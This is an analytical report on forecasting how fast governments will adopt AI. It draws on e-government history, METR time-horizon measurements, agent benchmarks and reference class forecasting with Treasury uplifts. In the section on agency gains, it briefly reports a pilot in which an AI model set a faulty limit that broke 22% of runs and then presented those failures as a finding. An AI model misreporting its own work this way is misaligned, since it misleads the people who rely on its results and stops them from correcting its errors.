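A national statute names the officer who must sign each certificate, so the city cannot combine the inspections until the legislature acts. The council votes on each department's budget separately, so a department that gives up its inspectors also gives up their funding. The records don't match either, because one department identifies a restaurant by its owner, another by its address and the third by its licence number. Even if the mayor solves all of this, the £2 million returns to the city's general budget, two department heads lose staff, and the one who gains them faces a year of disruption. The departments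 therefore remain separate, though nobody involved is foolish or lazy.

A private industry would probably behave differently. Kraemer and King use the example of Dell, a relative newcomer that organised itself around incoming orders, while its rivals built computers and then tried to sell them. Dell took customers from the older firms, which then had to copy it. A hygiene department can't lose its restaurants to a new competitor in this way.

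In the ICMA survey, only 14.4% of administrators named a lack of collaboration among departments as a barrier to e-government, and 17.5% named staff resistance. Far more named a lack of money (63.6%) or technical staff (62.8%). The first two figures are weak evidence against this account, because most e-government initiatives put information or forms on a website and took nothing away from any department. Staff who accepted those changes might still have resisted a merger.

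There is also a case for leaving departments alone. Kraemer and King asked what exactly was broken, and thought that technology probably should not produce new administrative structures. Hierarchies handle complicated tasks reasonably well over many years, and separate departments can protect people, for example by limiting what a tax office shares with the police. Some boundaries between agencies exist because a legislature wanted them, so predicting that they will disappear partly means predicting politics. Forecasters often treated every boundary as waste.

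### Electric motors and statutes

Some economists explain slow results from computers by comparing computers with electric power. In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David described how American factories adopted electricity. In steam-powered factories, an engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and builders could design single-storey factories around the flow of work.

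The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only a little over half by the early 1920s. David linked about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of these motors, around four decades after the first stations opened.

The first part of the comparison fits government well. An online form that feeds an unchanged procedure is like a new motor on an old shaft. American taxpayers, for example, e-file returns full of figures the IRS already holds. On the same timetable, agencies that went online in the mid-1990s would reach the halfway point in the mid-2030s, so the lack of reorganisation so far doesn't refute the idea of a long lag.

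The second part fits poorly. Factory owners kept the profit from a better layout, old buildings wore out, and new firms could start with the new design. Statutes do not wear out, though, and officials can patch old computer systems for decades. The nearest equivalent to a new factory is a new programme, such as Universal Credit, or a new state, such as post-Soviet Estonia.

Suppose a legislature rewrites the law behind each programme about once every 20 years, a 5% chance in any year, and officials can redesign the work only then. After ten years, about 40% of programmes (1 − 0.95^10) would have had at least one opportunity to reorganise. If officials use one opportunity in three, the yearly chance falls to about 1.7%, and they reorganise only about 15% of programmes in ten years. Better technology could raise the share of opportunities they use, but would not make the legislature act sooner.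 These figures are invented, but a forecaster could instead use a real count of how often a country rewrites its tax or benefit law.

### AI agents and the same procedures

Forecasters are now making claims of similar size about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In 2025 Gartner predicted that by 2029, 60% of government agencies worldwide would use agents to automate more than half of their transactional interactions with citizens, up from less than 10% in 2025. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi's government announced a strategy to become the first "AI-native" government by 2027, with every government process automated. This is a target, and the government that set it will also decide what counts as a process.

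Gartner's forecast gives a level and a date, but it is hard to check because nobody keeps a list of the world's government agencies or an agreed count of their interactions with citizens. Going from 10% to 60% in four years, as it implies, would raise the log-odds by about 0.65 a year, or more if the starting share was well below 10%. That is more than three times the rate at which American individuals took up e-filing, and about ten times the rate for businesses and tax-exempt bodies. It is closer to the rate at which individual British public workers took up chatbots, but an agency cannot hand over half its transactions as easily as an employee can open a chatbot.

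Most agencies are still at a much earlier stage. Of nearly 1,500 public-sector AI uses collected by the European Commission, 58% were still planned, in development or being piloted, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*. In a database for Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% were in operation, but researchers built it from public information, which is less likely to mention pilots. The share in operation has risen in recent European counts, but the OECD expected more progress by now because most of the projects it reviewed used older kinds of AI that have been available for years. It also had trouble finding out what became of earlier projects because governments seldom publish results after launch.

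The obstacles closely resemble those in the restaurant example. The OECD describes rules that prevent agencies from sharing data, or that public servants find unclear, and approvals that take months. Only 59% of its member countries had a data strategy for the public sector. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies, consulted 21 experts and listed 13 problems, including separate data systems, outdated computers and legal ambiguity. Because they searched for papers that mentioned challenges or barriers, their list is good evidence of which problems recur but not of how often those problems stop a project.

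Research on organisational change is thinner. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites 2025 work by Luca Tangi and colleagues, who argue that agencies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, structure, governance and culture. Xavier's article reviews existing work without testing this claim, which closely resembles what scholars said about e-government. Researchers do report that some agencies have created data teams, either as separate units or within existing departments. Similarly, Kraemer and King found in case studies covering thirty years that reform was mostly limited to the part of the organisation that processed information.

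In 2025 the Trump administration carried out the largest recent reorganisation of a rich country's government, for political and budgetary reasons. The United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, as a separate body, and the federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000. The administration also promoted AI that year, but crediting AI with the job losses would repeat the mistake of crediting computers with the federal staff cuts of the 1990s.

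Gartner's forecast could come true without any reorganisation. If an agent completed and submitted someone's tax return, the tax agency would count one more automated interaction, even though the law still required the return. To tell whether AI is reorganising government, forecasters should instead count the filing duties that legislatures repeal and the budgets and offices they merge or close.

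## Reasons the past may mislead about AI

The past record would mislead forecasters about AI in government if people have forgotten the forecasts that proved too low, or if AI can get past the obstacles that slowed the web. In either case, it would be a mistake to lower every new forecast and push back its date.

### Forecasts that were too low

Before the pandemic, Forrester expected Americans to make 36 million general medical visits by video or telephone in 2020. That spring it raised the forecast to 200 million, according to IR Global's *Now on Demand—Telehealth and COVID-19* (2020). Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, recorded 52.7 million telehealth visits that year, up from about 840,000 in 2019, according to CMS (2021), the agency that runs it. The two counts cover different kinds of visit, but Medicare's total alone was 46% higher than Forrester's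 original forecast for the whole country.

OPEN MINDS's *Nearly Half Of Medicare Primary Care Visits Were Provided Using Telehealth* reports that telehealth rose from under 1% of Medicare's primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April. American e-filing took roughly 15 years to make a similar climb. Telehealth's share then fell to about 30% in May as patients went back to their doctors' offices.

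Video calls were no better in April 2020 than in February, but the rules for using them had changed. Before the emergency, Medicare paid for telehealth mostly in rural areas, and generally only if the patient travelled to a clinic to take the call. The government waived both conditions and relaxed its enforcement of medical privacy rules. A curve fitted to earlier telehealth use would mostly have reflected the old rules, so it would have failed when they were relaxed.

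The same could happen with AI wherever a rule is the main obstacle. But doctors had almost no other way to see patients, while an agency whose counters and paper forms still work is under no such pressure. Forecasters also overcorrected. Forrester's *US Virtual Care Visits To Soar To More Than 1 Billion* (2020) forecast 900 million visits related to Covid-19 alone. The 52.7 million telehealth visits were made by the roughly 35 million people in traditional Medicare. If all Americans had used telehealth at that rate, the total would have been about 500 million, and even that is probably too high because older people see doctors more than most.

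India's identity and payment systems are in some ways better evidence, because they grew for years without a pandemic. The government issued the first Aadhaar number, a 12-digit ID tied to fingerprints and iris scans, in September 2010. It aimed to enrol 600 million people by 2014, reached about that number on time and passed a billion in April 2016.

Forecasts for digital payments in India missed in both directions. UPI, a system for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone, opened in 2016. In February 2017 the finance minister set a target of 25 billion digital payments, through UPI and several other channels, for the financial year 2017–18. Indians made about 20.7 billion, even counting channels outside the target, which was at least 17% short. In 2022 the Reserve Bank of India expected UPI payments to grow by an average of 50% a year until 2025. They grew by 59% a year, from 46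 billion in 2021–22 to 186 billion in 2024–25, ending 20% above the level the bank's growth rate implied.

Few tax or benefit agencies start with the conditions that helped Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system, to spread. Aadhaar's managers paid enrolment agencies for each person they signed up, and UPI let private apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay compete for users on a shared public system. Neither project had to replace an old system while officials were still using it. UPI also benefited in November 2016, when the government suddenly withdrew banknotes that made up 86% of the currency by value. The nearest AI equivalent would be a government that accepted claims from any citizen's own AI assistant and let companies compete to provide the assistants. AI use could spread much faster that way than through anything an agency builds for itself.

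### A technology that keeps improving

A web form in 2010 did much the same thing as one in 2000, so any gains had to come from more people using it or from agencies changing how they worked. AI models, by contrast, improve while agencies are still deciding whether to buy them.

METR measures AI capability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, mostly on software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, the time horizon would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000, during a 36-month government IT project, which is about the average length in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample.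 Planning on that much growth would be rash, but a business case built around today's models will be out of date before the system opens.

The trend has held up under some scrutiny. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, a little slower than the November figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

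*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress less impressive than it looked on METR's chart, but horizons have been above 30 minutes since early 2025, so the finding explains little of the growth since then.

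Even people close to the measurements struggle to forecast them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model then scored about 12 hours, against about five for its predecessor. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks by then, but the forecast may have been better than Cotra thought in March.

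### What the gains mean for an agency

A computer or a clear standard can settle whether answers to METR's tasks are right, but much office work can't be checked that way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate, on METR's scale, how long a task AI can complete. Naam then compared those estimates with what OpenAI and Google reported from inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam derived the estimates from a different index of benchmark scores, which adds error, and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could finish. These two problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

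But OpenAI also reports rapid improvement. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agency that gave up on AI after trying it on one task might have succeeded with a different task, or with the same task a few months later.

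The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

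How useful an AI's work is depends largely on how long it takes to check. Suppose an official needs *h* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check an AI's version, which is right with probability *p*. If the official redoes the wrong ones from scratch, the average time per task is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is shorter than *h* only when *c* is less than *p* × *h*. For a 20-minute task that needs a 12-minute check, using the AI adds two minutes on average if *p* is 0.5 and saves four if *p* is 0.8.

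A model can improve for years without saving an agency any time, and then start to save a lot. Epoch has seen this with one basic kind of chart. Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, so Epoch dropped the chart from the test and now partly automates that step. A forecaster who extended a flat trend in past savings would miss such a jump, which seems to me the best reason to distrust the old record on time saved.

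The jump in AI capability will come later for tasks where it is hard to say what a right answer is. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The index still needs human judges, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

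None of these tests includes a benefit claim or a planning appeal. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They looked for tests that followed a whole process whose steps depend on one another, used realistic tasks, came from public sector work, and reported both cost and fairness between groups of people. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight covered a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and climate finance. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%.

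The researchers used a language model to sort the papers. In the sample that people also labelled, the model classed 27.3% of papers as covering a whole process, while people classed only 8.8% that way, so even the count of eight may be too high. Newer benchmarks may fill the gap, but there is little commercial reason to build them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks that deliberately omits government, because its makers chose the fields where the most capable models are worth their price.

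Models may already be good enough for many agency tasks, even where tests are missing. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that much public sector work is repetitive, consistent and well documented, which suits automation. But a time horizon measured on software tasks can't establish that the models are good enough for agency work.

### Whether AI can speed up the slow steps

Better models might also shorten the projects themselves. In a trial that ended in early 2025, the Government Digital Service gave AI coding assistants to developers across the British government, who estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day, about an eighth of their working time. They used only 15% of the generated code unedited. As with the Copilot figures, nobody timed the work, but the tools have improved a great deal since.

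In 2025 the British government tested Extract, a tool that turns scanned planning documents and maps into usable data, with three English councils. Extract took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Even if an official then spent 20 minutes checking each record, the work would go at least two and a half times as fast. Agencies tend to postpone jobs like cleaning up paper files for decades, so this speedup could matter more than faster coding.

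AI looks less promising for procurement, and comparable measurements seem to be lacking. AI can draft a specification in minutes, but drafting may not be the slow part. Hill describes commercial teams that expect to run a long competition even where British law allows a quicker process, and officials who fear locking their department into a supplier. They work from frameworks designed for five-year outsourcing contracts. Better drafting would not remove these obstacles.

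Consider a hypothetical project that takes 36 months:

| Step | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, of which two months are drafting | 8 | 6.5 |
| Cleaning up old records | 6 | 1.5 |
| Writing and testing software | 12 | 3 |
| Approvals, legal changes and staff training | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 21 |

The second column shows a project in which AI makes drafting, records and software work four times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. The project is 42%, or 15 months, shorter. Even if AI did those three jobs instantly, the project would still take 16 months. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found 4.2 points of cost risk per extra year, so the shorter project might also carry about five points less risk. These would be large gains, and the old figures for project length would be too pessimistic.

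AI might make some projects unnecessary. An agent that can read a screen and press keys could use an old benefit system as a clerk does, without the new connections between systems, which are the riskiest part of such projects. Web technology offered nothing similar. But an agent can repeat one misreading of the rules across thousands of cases before anyone notices, and the law still makes a named official answerable for each case. Agencies would have to limit how fast the agent works or closely check samples of its decisions, and it is too early to know how much of the benefit would remain.

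### Which projects people write about

Most stories about government technology are about disasters. Suppose a country finishes 1,000 projects, of which 100 fail badly. If journalists, auditors and scholars write about 60% of the failures and 2% of the rest, there will be 60 accounts of failures and 18 of other projects. A reader of those accounts would conclude that 77% of projects fail badly, when the true share is 10%.

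Research on algorithms in government also pays more attention to failures than to successes. Writers often cite the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and MIDAS, a Michigan system that did the same to unemployed people. Far fewer mention the US Postal Service, which has successfully used AI on a huge scale to read handwritten addresses since the late 1990s. It then had 55 centres where clerks typed in the addresses that machines could not read. The software allowed it to close most of them, leaving no more than two by the mid-2010s.

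The objection is right about the British programmes described earlier, which are famous because they went wrong. It applies much less to the figures, because the IRS counted every return, Budzier and Flyvbjerg requested records from whole departments, and the Danish review covered all projects above a certain size. Some of the bias also makes projects look more successful than they were, because the largest study of overruns left out cancelled projects, suppliers publicise their successes, and governments seldom publish results for AI systems after launch.

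Optimistic forecasts are also more likely to be published. A firm can sell a report that predicts a $602 billion market, but hardly anyone would pay for one that predicts little change, as Norris did for 2020 in a forecast that is unusual for having been written down. Published forecasts are therefore probably more optimistic than what informed people privately expected. The discount learned from past forecasts applies to published forecasts of the same kind, and applying it to a cautious internal estimate would make that estimate too low.

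### "Normal technology" and its opponents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through organisations. They expect this last stage to take decades, and longest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws set its pace. They accept that models may improve quickly, so METR's chart is not evidence against their forecast, however steep it gets.

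They also respond to the point that individuals took up chatbots very fast, citing an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, even though around 40% of American adults had used it by 2024. Their thesis shares a weakness with the stage models. "Decades" gives no date, so slow progress in any given year will always seem to confirm it.

The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, has argued for much faster change in government. Its 2024 paper *Governing in the Age of AI*, written with the AI company Faculty, estimated the possible gain at £40 billion a year. A companion paper estimated that AI could save public sector workers about a fifth of their time. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could do. This is a strange way to check, though the judgements are probably less optimistic now that models have improved. On a public sector pay bill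 of £270 billion, a fifth of staff time is worth £54 billion, so a gain of £40 billion would require putting about three quarters of the saved time to good use. The institute knows that this won't happen by itself and urges ministers to reorganise the state around the technology, so its figure is closer to a business case than to a prediction.

Others think ministers may matter less than the capabilities of AI models. According to Naam, *AI 2027* and similar forecasts predict that by next year AI systems will complete tasks that would take a person years. Such a system could redesign an agency's procedures, rewrite its software and draft the legislation, leaving people only the decisions. Xavier reports that the OECD's scenarios to 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and that the OECD finds too little evidence to rule any of them out.

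The disagreement about government is mostly over how much of their work agencies will let AI do, and how soon. Statisticians could help settle it by counting several things. The thresholds below are rough, but someone has to choose them before the results come in.

| Observation by the end of 2029 | Favours slow diffusion | Favours rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| Public employees' working hours spent using AI | Under 10% | Over a third |
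| Time from approval to live service, for AI that works on case records | Still two years or more | Usually under a year |
| Routine tax or benefit decisions made without an official reviewing each one | Confined to pilots and older rule-based systems | Normal in several countries, with no more successful appeals |
| Cases closed per official | Rises by 1% or 2% a year | Rises by 10% or more a year |

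The number of cases closed per official is the most informative of these measures, because both sides can accept that models will keep improving. At the current pace, models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If cases closed per official barely moved in that time, the agencies, not the models, would almost certainly be the limit. If the number rose soon after each new generation of models, the past record would be a poor guide to AI.

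## Adjusting a forecast of AI adoption in government

How much to adjust a forecast for past optimism depends on how far similar forecasts missed and how similar the new case is. Reference class forecasting is a way to quantify both. The forecaster collects finished cases that resemble the planned one, looks at how they turned out, places the new case among them, and adjusts only for documented differences.

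### Starting from finished cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They distinguished what a planner knows about the case at hand from what the planner knows about how similar cases ended. They argued that people rely almost entirely on the case at hand, even when they remember missing earlier deadlines, and called the result the planning fallacy. For example, a building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is high.

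*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes Kahneman's own example of a team writing a school curriculum. Everyone on the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member who knew of comparable teams how they had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The member had known this but had not used it in his estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

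The 1977 procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar cases with known results.
2. Find the average and the spread of those results.
3. Make an ordinary estimate for the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, on a scale (ρ) from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfectly.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average: forecast = average + ρ × (estimate − average).

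In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The adjusted forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. If ρ is 0.4, a planner who knows a fair amount about a project can justify a range only 8% narrower than that of a planner who knows just its type.

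Bent Flyvbjerg later adapted the method for governments. His version drops the planner's estimate of ρ and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a project is different. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an estimate should either match the record of the class or come with very clear evidence that the risks are higher or lower.

### The Treasury's percentages

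Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* requires officials to add a percentage, called an uplift, to their estimates of cost and time. For "equipment and development", which includes software development, it sets the uplift at 10% to 200% on capital cost and 10% to 54% on duration. Officials start at the top of the range and may reduce the uplift only to the extent that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns, such as a weak business case. Someone independent should confirm that they have done so.

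Suppose a department estimates that an AI system for handling benefit claims will cost £10 million. The full 200% uplift raises the estimate to £30 million. If the team can document that it has dealt with causes that account for 40% of past overruns, the uplift falls to 120% and the estimate to £22 million.

The rule is still in force. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million infrastructure project begins with an uplift of £66 million. The planners find a risk worth £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it, which reduces the uplift to £36 million and the total cost from £166 million to £146 million.

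HM Treasury gave no percentage for adjusting benefits because its consultants lacked the data. It advises officials to calculate a switching value, which is how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. The lack of a percentage is a serious gap for AI, because licence costs are easy to know and nearly all the optimism is about benefits.

### Evidence that the method works

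Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Researchers have since tested it many times, mostly on construction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results. For example, *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it forecast cost and time more accurately than the usual techniques. A study of Iceland's road agency found no urgent need for it, because the agency's existing forecasts were already good.

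In many of these tests, researchers worked out what the method would have forecast for projects that had already finished. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at real forecasts. The average overrun on large British public projects was 38% before the 2003 rule, and the average on 39 large transport projects that the government approved after it was 5%. The estimates for those 39 projects were meant to hold half the time, and 62% of the projects came in on budget. For 68 American transport projects whose planners had used another method, the estimates were meant to hold 70% of the time but held 53% of the time.

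The drop from 38% to 5% makes the British result look better than it is. The earlier figure covers 50 public projects of several kinds, including buildings and equipment. The later budgets include the uplift, so overruns would have shrunk even if the projects had cost as much as before. The worst British project still overran by 176%, and results varied more among British projects than American ones. The method appears to have corrected the average without removing the extreme cases. The share of projects within budget is a more useful test for a forecaster, and the British estimates did well on it. If each project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, 24 or more of the 39 would do so about one time in ten, so the result fits estimates that were accurate or slightly cautious. The American shortfall is far too large to be due to chance.

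In *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, Themsen concludes that reference class forecasting does not produce more accurate estimates. He studied a Danish rail signalling programme costing 23.6 billion kroner, which missed its objectives even though its planners had used the method. One failure is weak evidence for his conclusion, since half of all projects should exceed an estimate designed to hold half the time.

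Two objections apply more directly to AI. Park reports a worry that planners will lower their estimates once they know that someone will add an uplift, and that agencies tend to spend whatever contingency they are given. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, which found that applying the method would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones, and would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance. A government that applied a 200% uplift to a cheap trial of an AI tool could also stop a good project, because a failed trial costs little and a successful one might save a lot.

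The closest evidence on forecasting events, rather than building costs, comes from a study of 399 political forecasters. Those trained in probabilistic reasoning, including the use of comparison classes, were more accurate than those who were not. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, cites the study in a review of the method. The firm has an interest in the method's success, but the study was independent of the firm.

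### Which cases to compare with

The usual objection to the method is that whoever picks the reference class picks the answer. The review belongs to Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the firm wrote for Britain's transport department. Its figures on IT projects show how large the problem can be. Suppose a British agency plans to build an AI system in 24 months:

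| Reference class | Typical (median) result | Result that 80% of projects beat or match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,318 IT projects worldwide | 24 months | 38 months |
| 36 British IT projects | 36 months | 58 months |

The typical project worldwide finished on time, while the typical British one took 51% longer than planned. British projects went over budget by an average of 9%, compared with 42% worldwide. An official who wanted the project approved could justify using the worldwide figures for time and the British ones for cost.

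A narrower reference class is usually more similar to the case being forecast but contains fewer past cases. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher, who could compare a new novel with the author's few other books or with the larger and more varied class of all hardback novels. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes of different breadth, and the narrowest, projects from the same company, gave the most accurate forecasts. But Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 cases too few, and by that standard its own class of 16 British IT projects with data on benefits is too small.

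Planners have sometimes had to borrow a reference class from another field. Until 2020, the transport department adjusted the estimated cost of its IT systems by 51%, the Treasury's figure for non-standard buildings such as specialist hospitals. When the consultants measured IT projects at the same stage of planning, the average overrun was 50%. The close match was luck, but it suggests that a borrowed class can be better than none.

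Very few government AI systems that work on case records have been finished so far, so forecasters will also have to borrow a reference class from other technology. Earlier office software rollouts are a sensible class for a chatbot, and government IT projects are a sensible class for AI inside a benefit system. To reduce the risk of choosing a class for the forecast it produces, a forecaster can name the class before looking at its results, try at least one other, and publish both forecasts if they differ.

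### Five recurring errors

Five errors recur in e-government forecasts often enough to correct for. The error sizes below are measured, and the corrections are judgements based on them.

| Error | Measured size | Correction | AI forecasts it applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking availability for use | Under 1% of governments' transactions with the public were online in 2001, when most US states were said to be in the "transaction phase" | Multiply by a rate of use measured in a similar office, or forecast only availability | Licence deals, counts of AI uses, shares of agencies "using" agents | Wright |
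| Dates too early | 1.56 times the planned time for US e-filing; typically 1.51 for British IT projects | Multiply the time remaining by about 1.5 | Rollout targets, services run by AI agents | Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee; Oxford Global Projects |
| Averages that ignore the fat tail | 18% of public IT projects overran by more than 25%, and their median overrun was 130% | Budget for the 80th percentile, about 50% over, and set a point at which to cancel | AI built into tax, benefit or court systems | Budzier and Flyvbjerg; Oxford Global Projects |
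| A realised share of 1 | British online services had captured perhaps 38% of the saving that unit costs implied | Multiply by about 0.3 unless the agency has measured its own share | Hours saved, national savings such as Britain's £45 billion | Government Digital Service |
| Reorganisation assumed | 2.4% of American local governments' answers reported fewer staff because of e-government | Assume the same agencies and duties until a legislature changes them | "AI-native" government, merged departments | ICMA |

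The overrun figures come from projects that already had a full business case. At the earliest planning stage, the typical overrun is still zero, but the 80th percentile is 111% instead of 50%. Many AI announcements come even earlier, so their budgets need a wider range.

Forecasters can easily apply the corrections twice. Verify's forecast benefits fell to a quarter of the original, and low uptake accounts for nearly all of that cut. A forecaster who had cut the number of users to a quarter and then cut the benefits by the same proportion would have ended up with about 6% of the original forecast. The corrections are meant for published forecasts and business cases. An internal estimate that already includes a measured rate of use needs no further discount for low uptake.

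### A forecast for 2030

Suppose a government had forecast in January 2025 that 80% of its staff would use AI at work by January 2030. American e-filing took 1.56 times as long as Congress had allowed. If AI adoption were delayed by the same ratio, the five years would become 7.8, and the government would reach 80% in October 2032.

A single case is a poor reference class, but other forecasts of uptake give a similar middle value. American tax payments over the web took about 1.4 times as long as Forrester had forecast. India's instant payments grew faster than its central bank expected, so their factor was below 1. Verify never reached its forecast, so its factor is infinite. Including the first case, the median of the four factors is about 1.5, but they have no finite average. Four cases are still far too few for a reliable reference class, and their outcomes range from beating the forecast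 to never reaching it.

Newer evidence removes the reason to delay a forecast of individual use. The surveys by Esnaashari and colleagues and their predecessors imply that about 47% of British public workers were current users of generative AI in March 2025, and that the log-odds of use had been rising by about 0.85 a year. Reaching 80% by January 2030 would require a rise of only 0.31 a year, so the forecast would come true even if growth slowed by almost two thirds. For use to reach 80% as late as October 2032, growth would have to fall to 0.20 a year, almost exactly the speed of e-filing. Applying the 1.56 to staff use of chatbots therefore means predicting that adoption will suddenly slow to less than a quarter of its recent rate. That could happen if a large group refuses to use AI, but the surveys show no sign of it yet.

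IT projects are the relevant reference class for a forecast that AI agents will settle half of an agency's routine claims by January 2030. Surveys of chatbot use are almost no evidence about the date, because an official who drafts emails with a chatbot has done nothing to connect it to the claims database. The typical British factor of 1.51 moves the date to July 2032, and the 80th percentile, 2.4, moves it to January 2037. The worldwide median leaves it at January 2030.

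These dates leave out some delays because the factors cover only the time between approval and opening. The agency may not have approved the project in January 2025, and some claimants will need time to switch after it opens. However, AI may shorten the work of cleaning records and writing software, which would make the dates earlier. A forecaster could drop the factor once about 20 AI services that work on live case files have opened, if records of their planned and actual opening dates show that the typical one was on time.

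### A forecast of savings

The time that staff reported saving in the largest British trial of Copilot, 26 minutes in a working day of 7.4 hours, is 5.9% of the day. A minister might announce that AI will save 5.9% of the pay bill. The table puts that figure through the rest of the savings formula, in a central case with a low and a high one:

| | Low | Central | High | Where the figures come from |
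|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 40% | 60% | 90% | Assumed |
| Share of those who use it | 40% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Working time saved | 4.3% | 5.9% | 15% | Users' estimates in two British trials; the high figure is assumed |
| Realised share | 10% | 30% | 50% | Assumed |
| **Saving, as a share of the pay bill** | 0.07% | 0.5% | 5.4% | Calculated |
| Cost of licences | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.60% | £300 a year for each person with access, whose employment costs £45,000 |
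| **Saving after licences** | −0.20% | 0.13% | 4.8% | Calculated |

In the central case, the saving is about an eleventh of the headline figure, and licences cost three quarters of that saving. The agency could halve the licence cost by taking licences away from people who don't use them, which would raise the net saving from 0.13% to about 0.33% of the pay bill.

The high case is nearly 80 times the low one. That range would be too wide if the four inputs varied independently, because they would rarely all be low at once, but they probably move together. A tool that saves an hour a day will attract more users than one that saves ten minutes, and managers will more easily put the hour to use. The high case therefore isn't far-fetched if AI takes over whole tasks, though supporting it would require evidence that the time saved had roughly two and a half times the value found in 2024.

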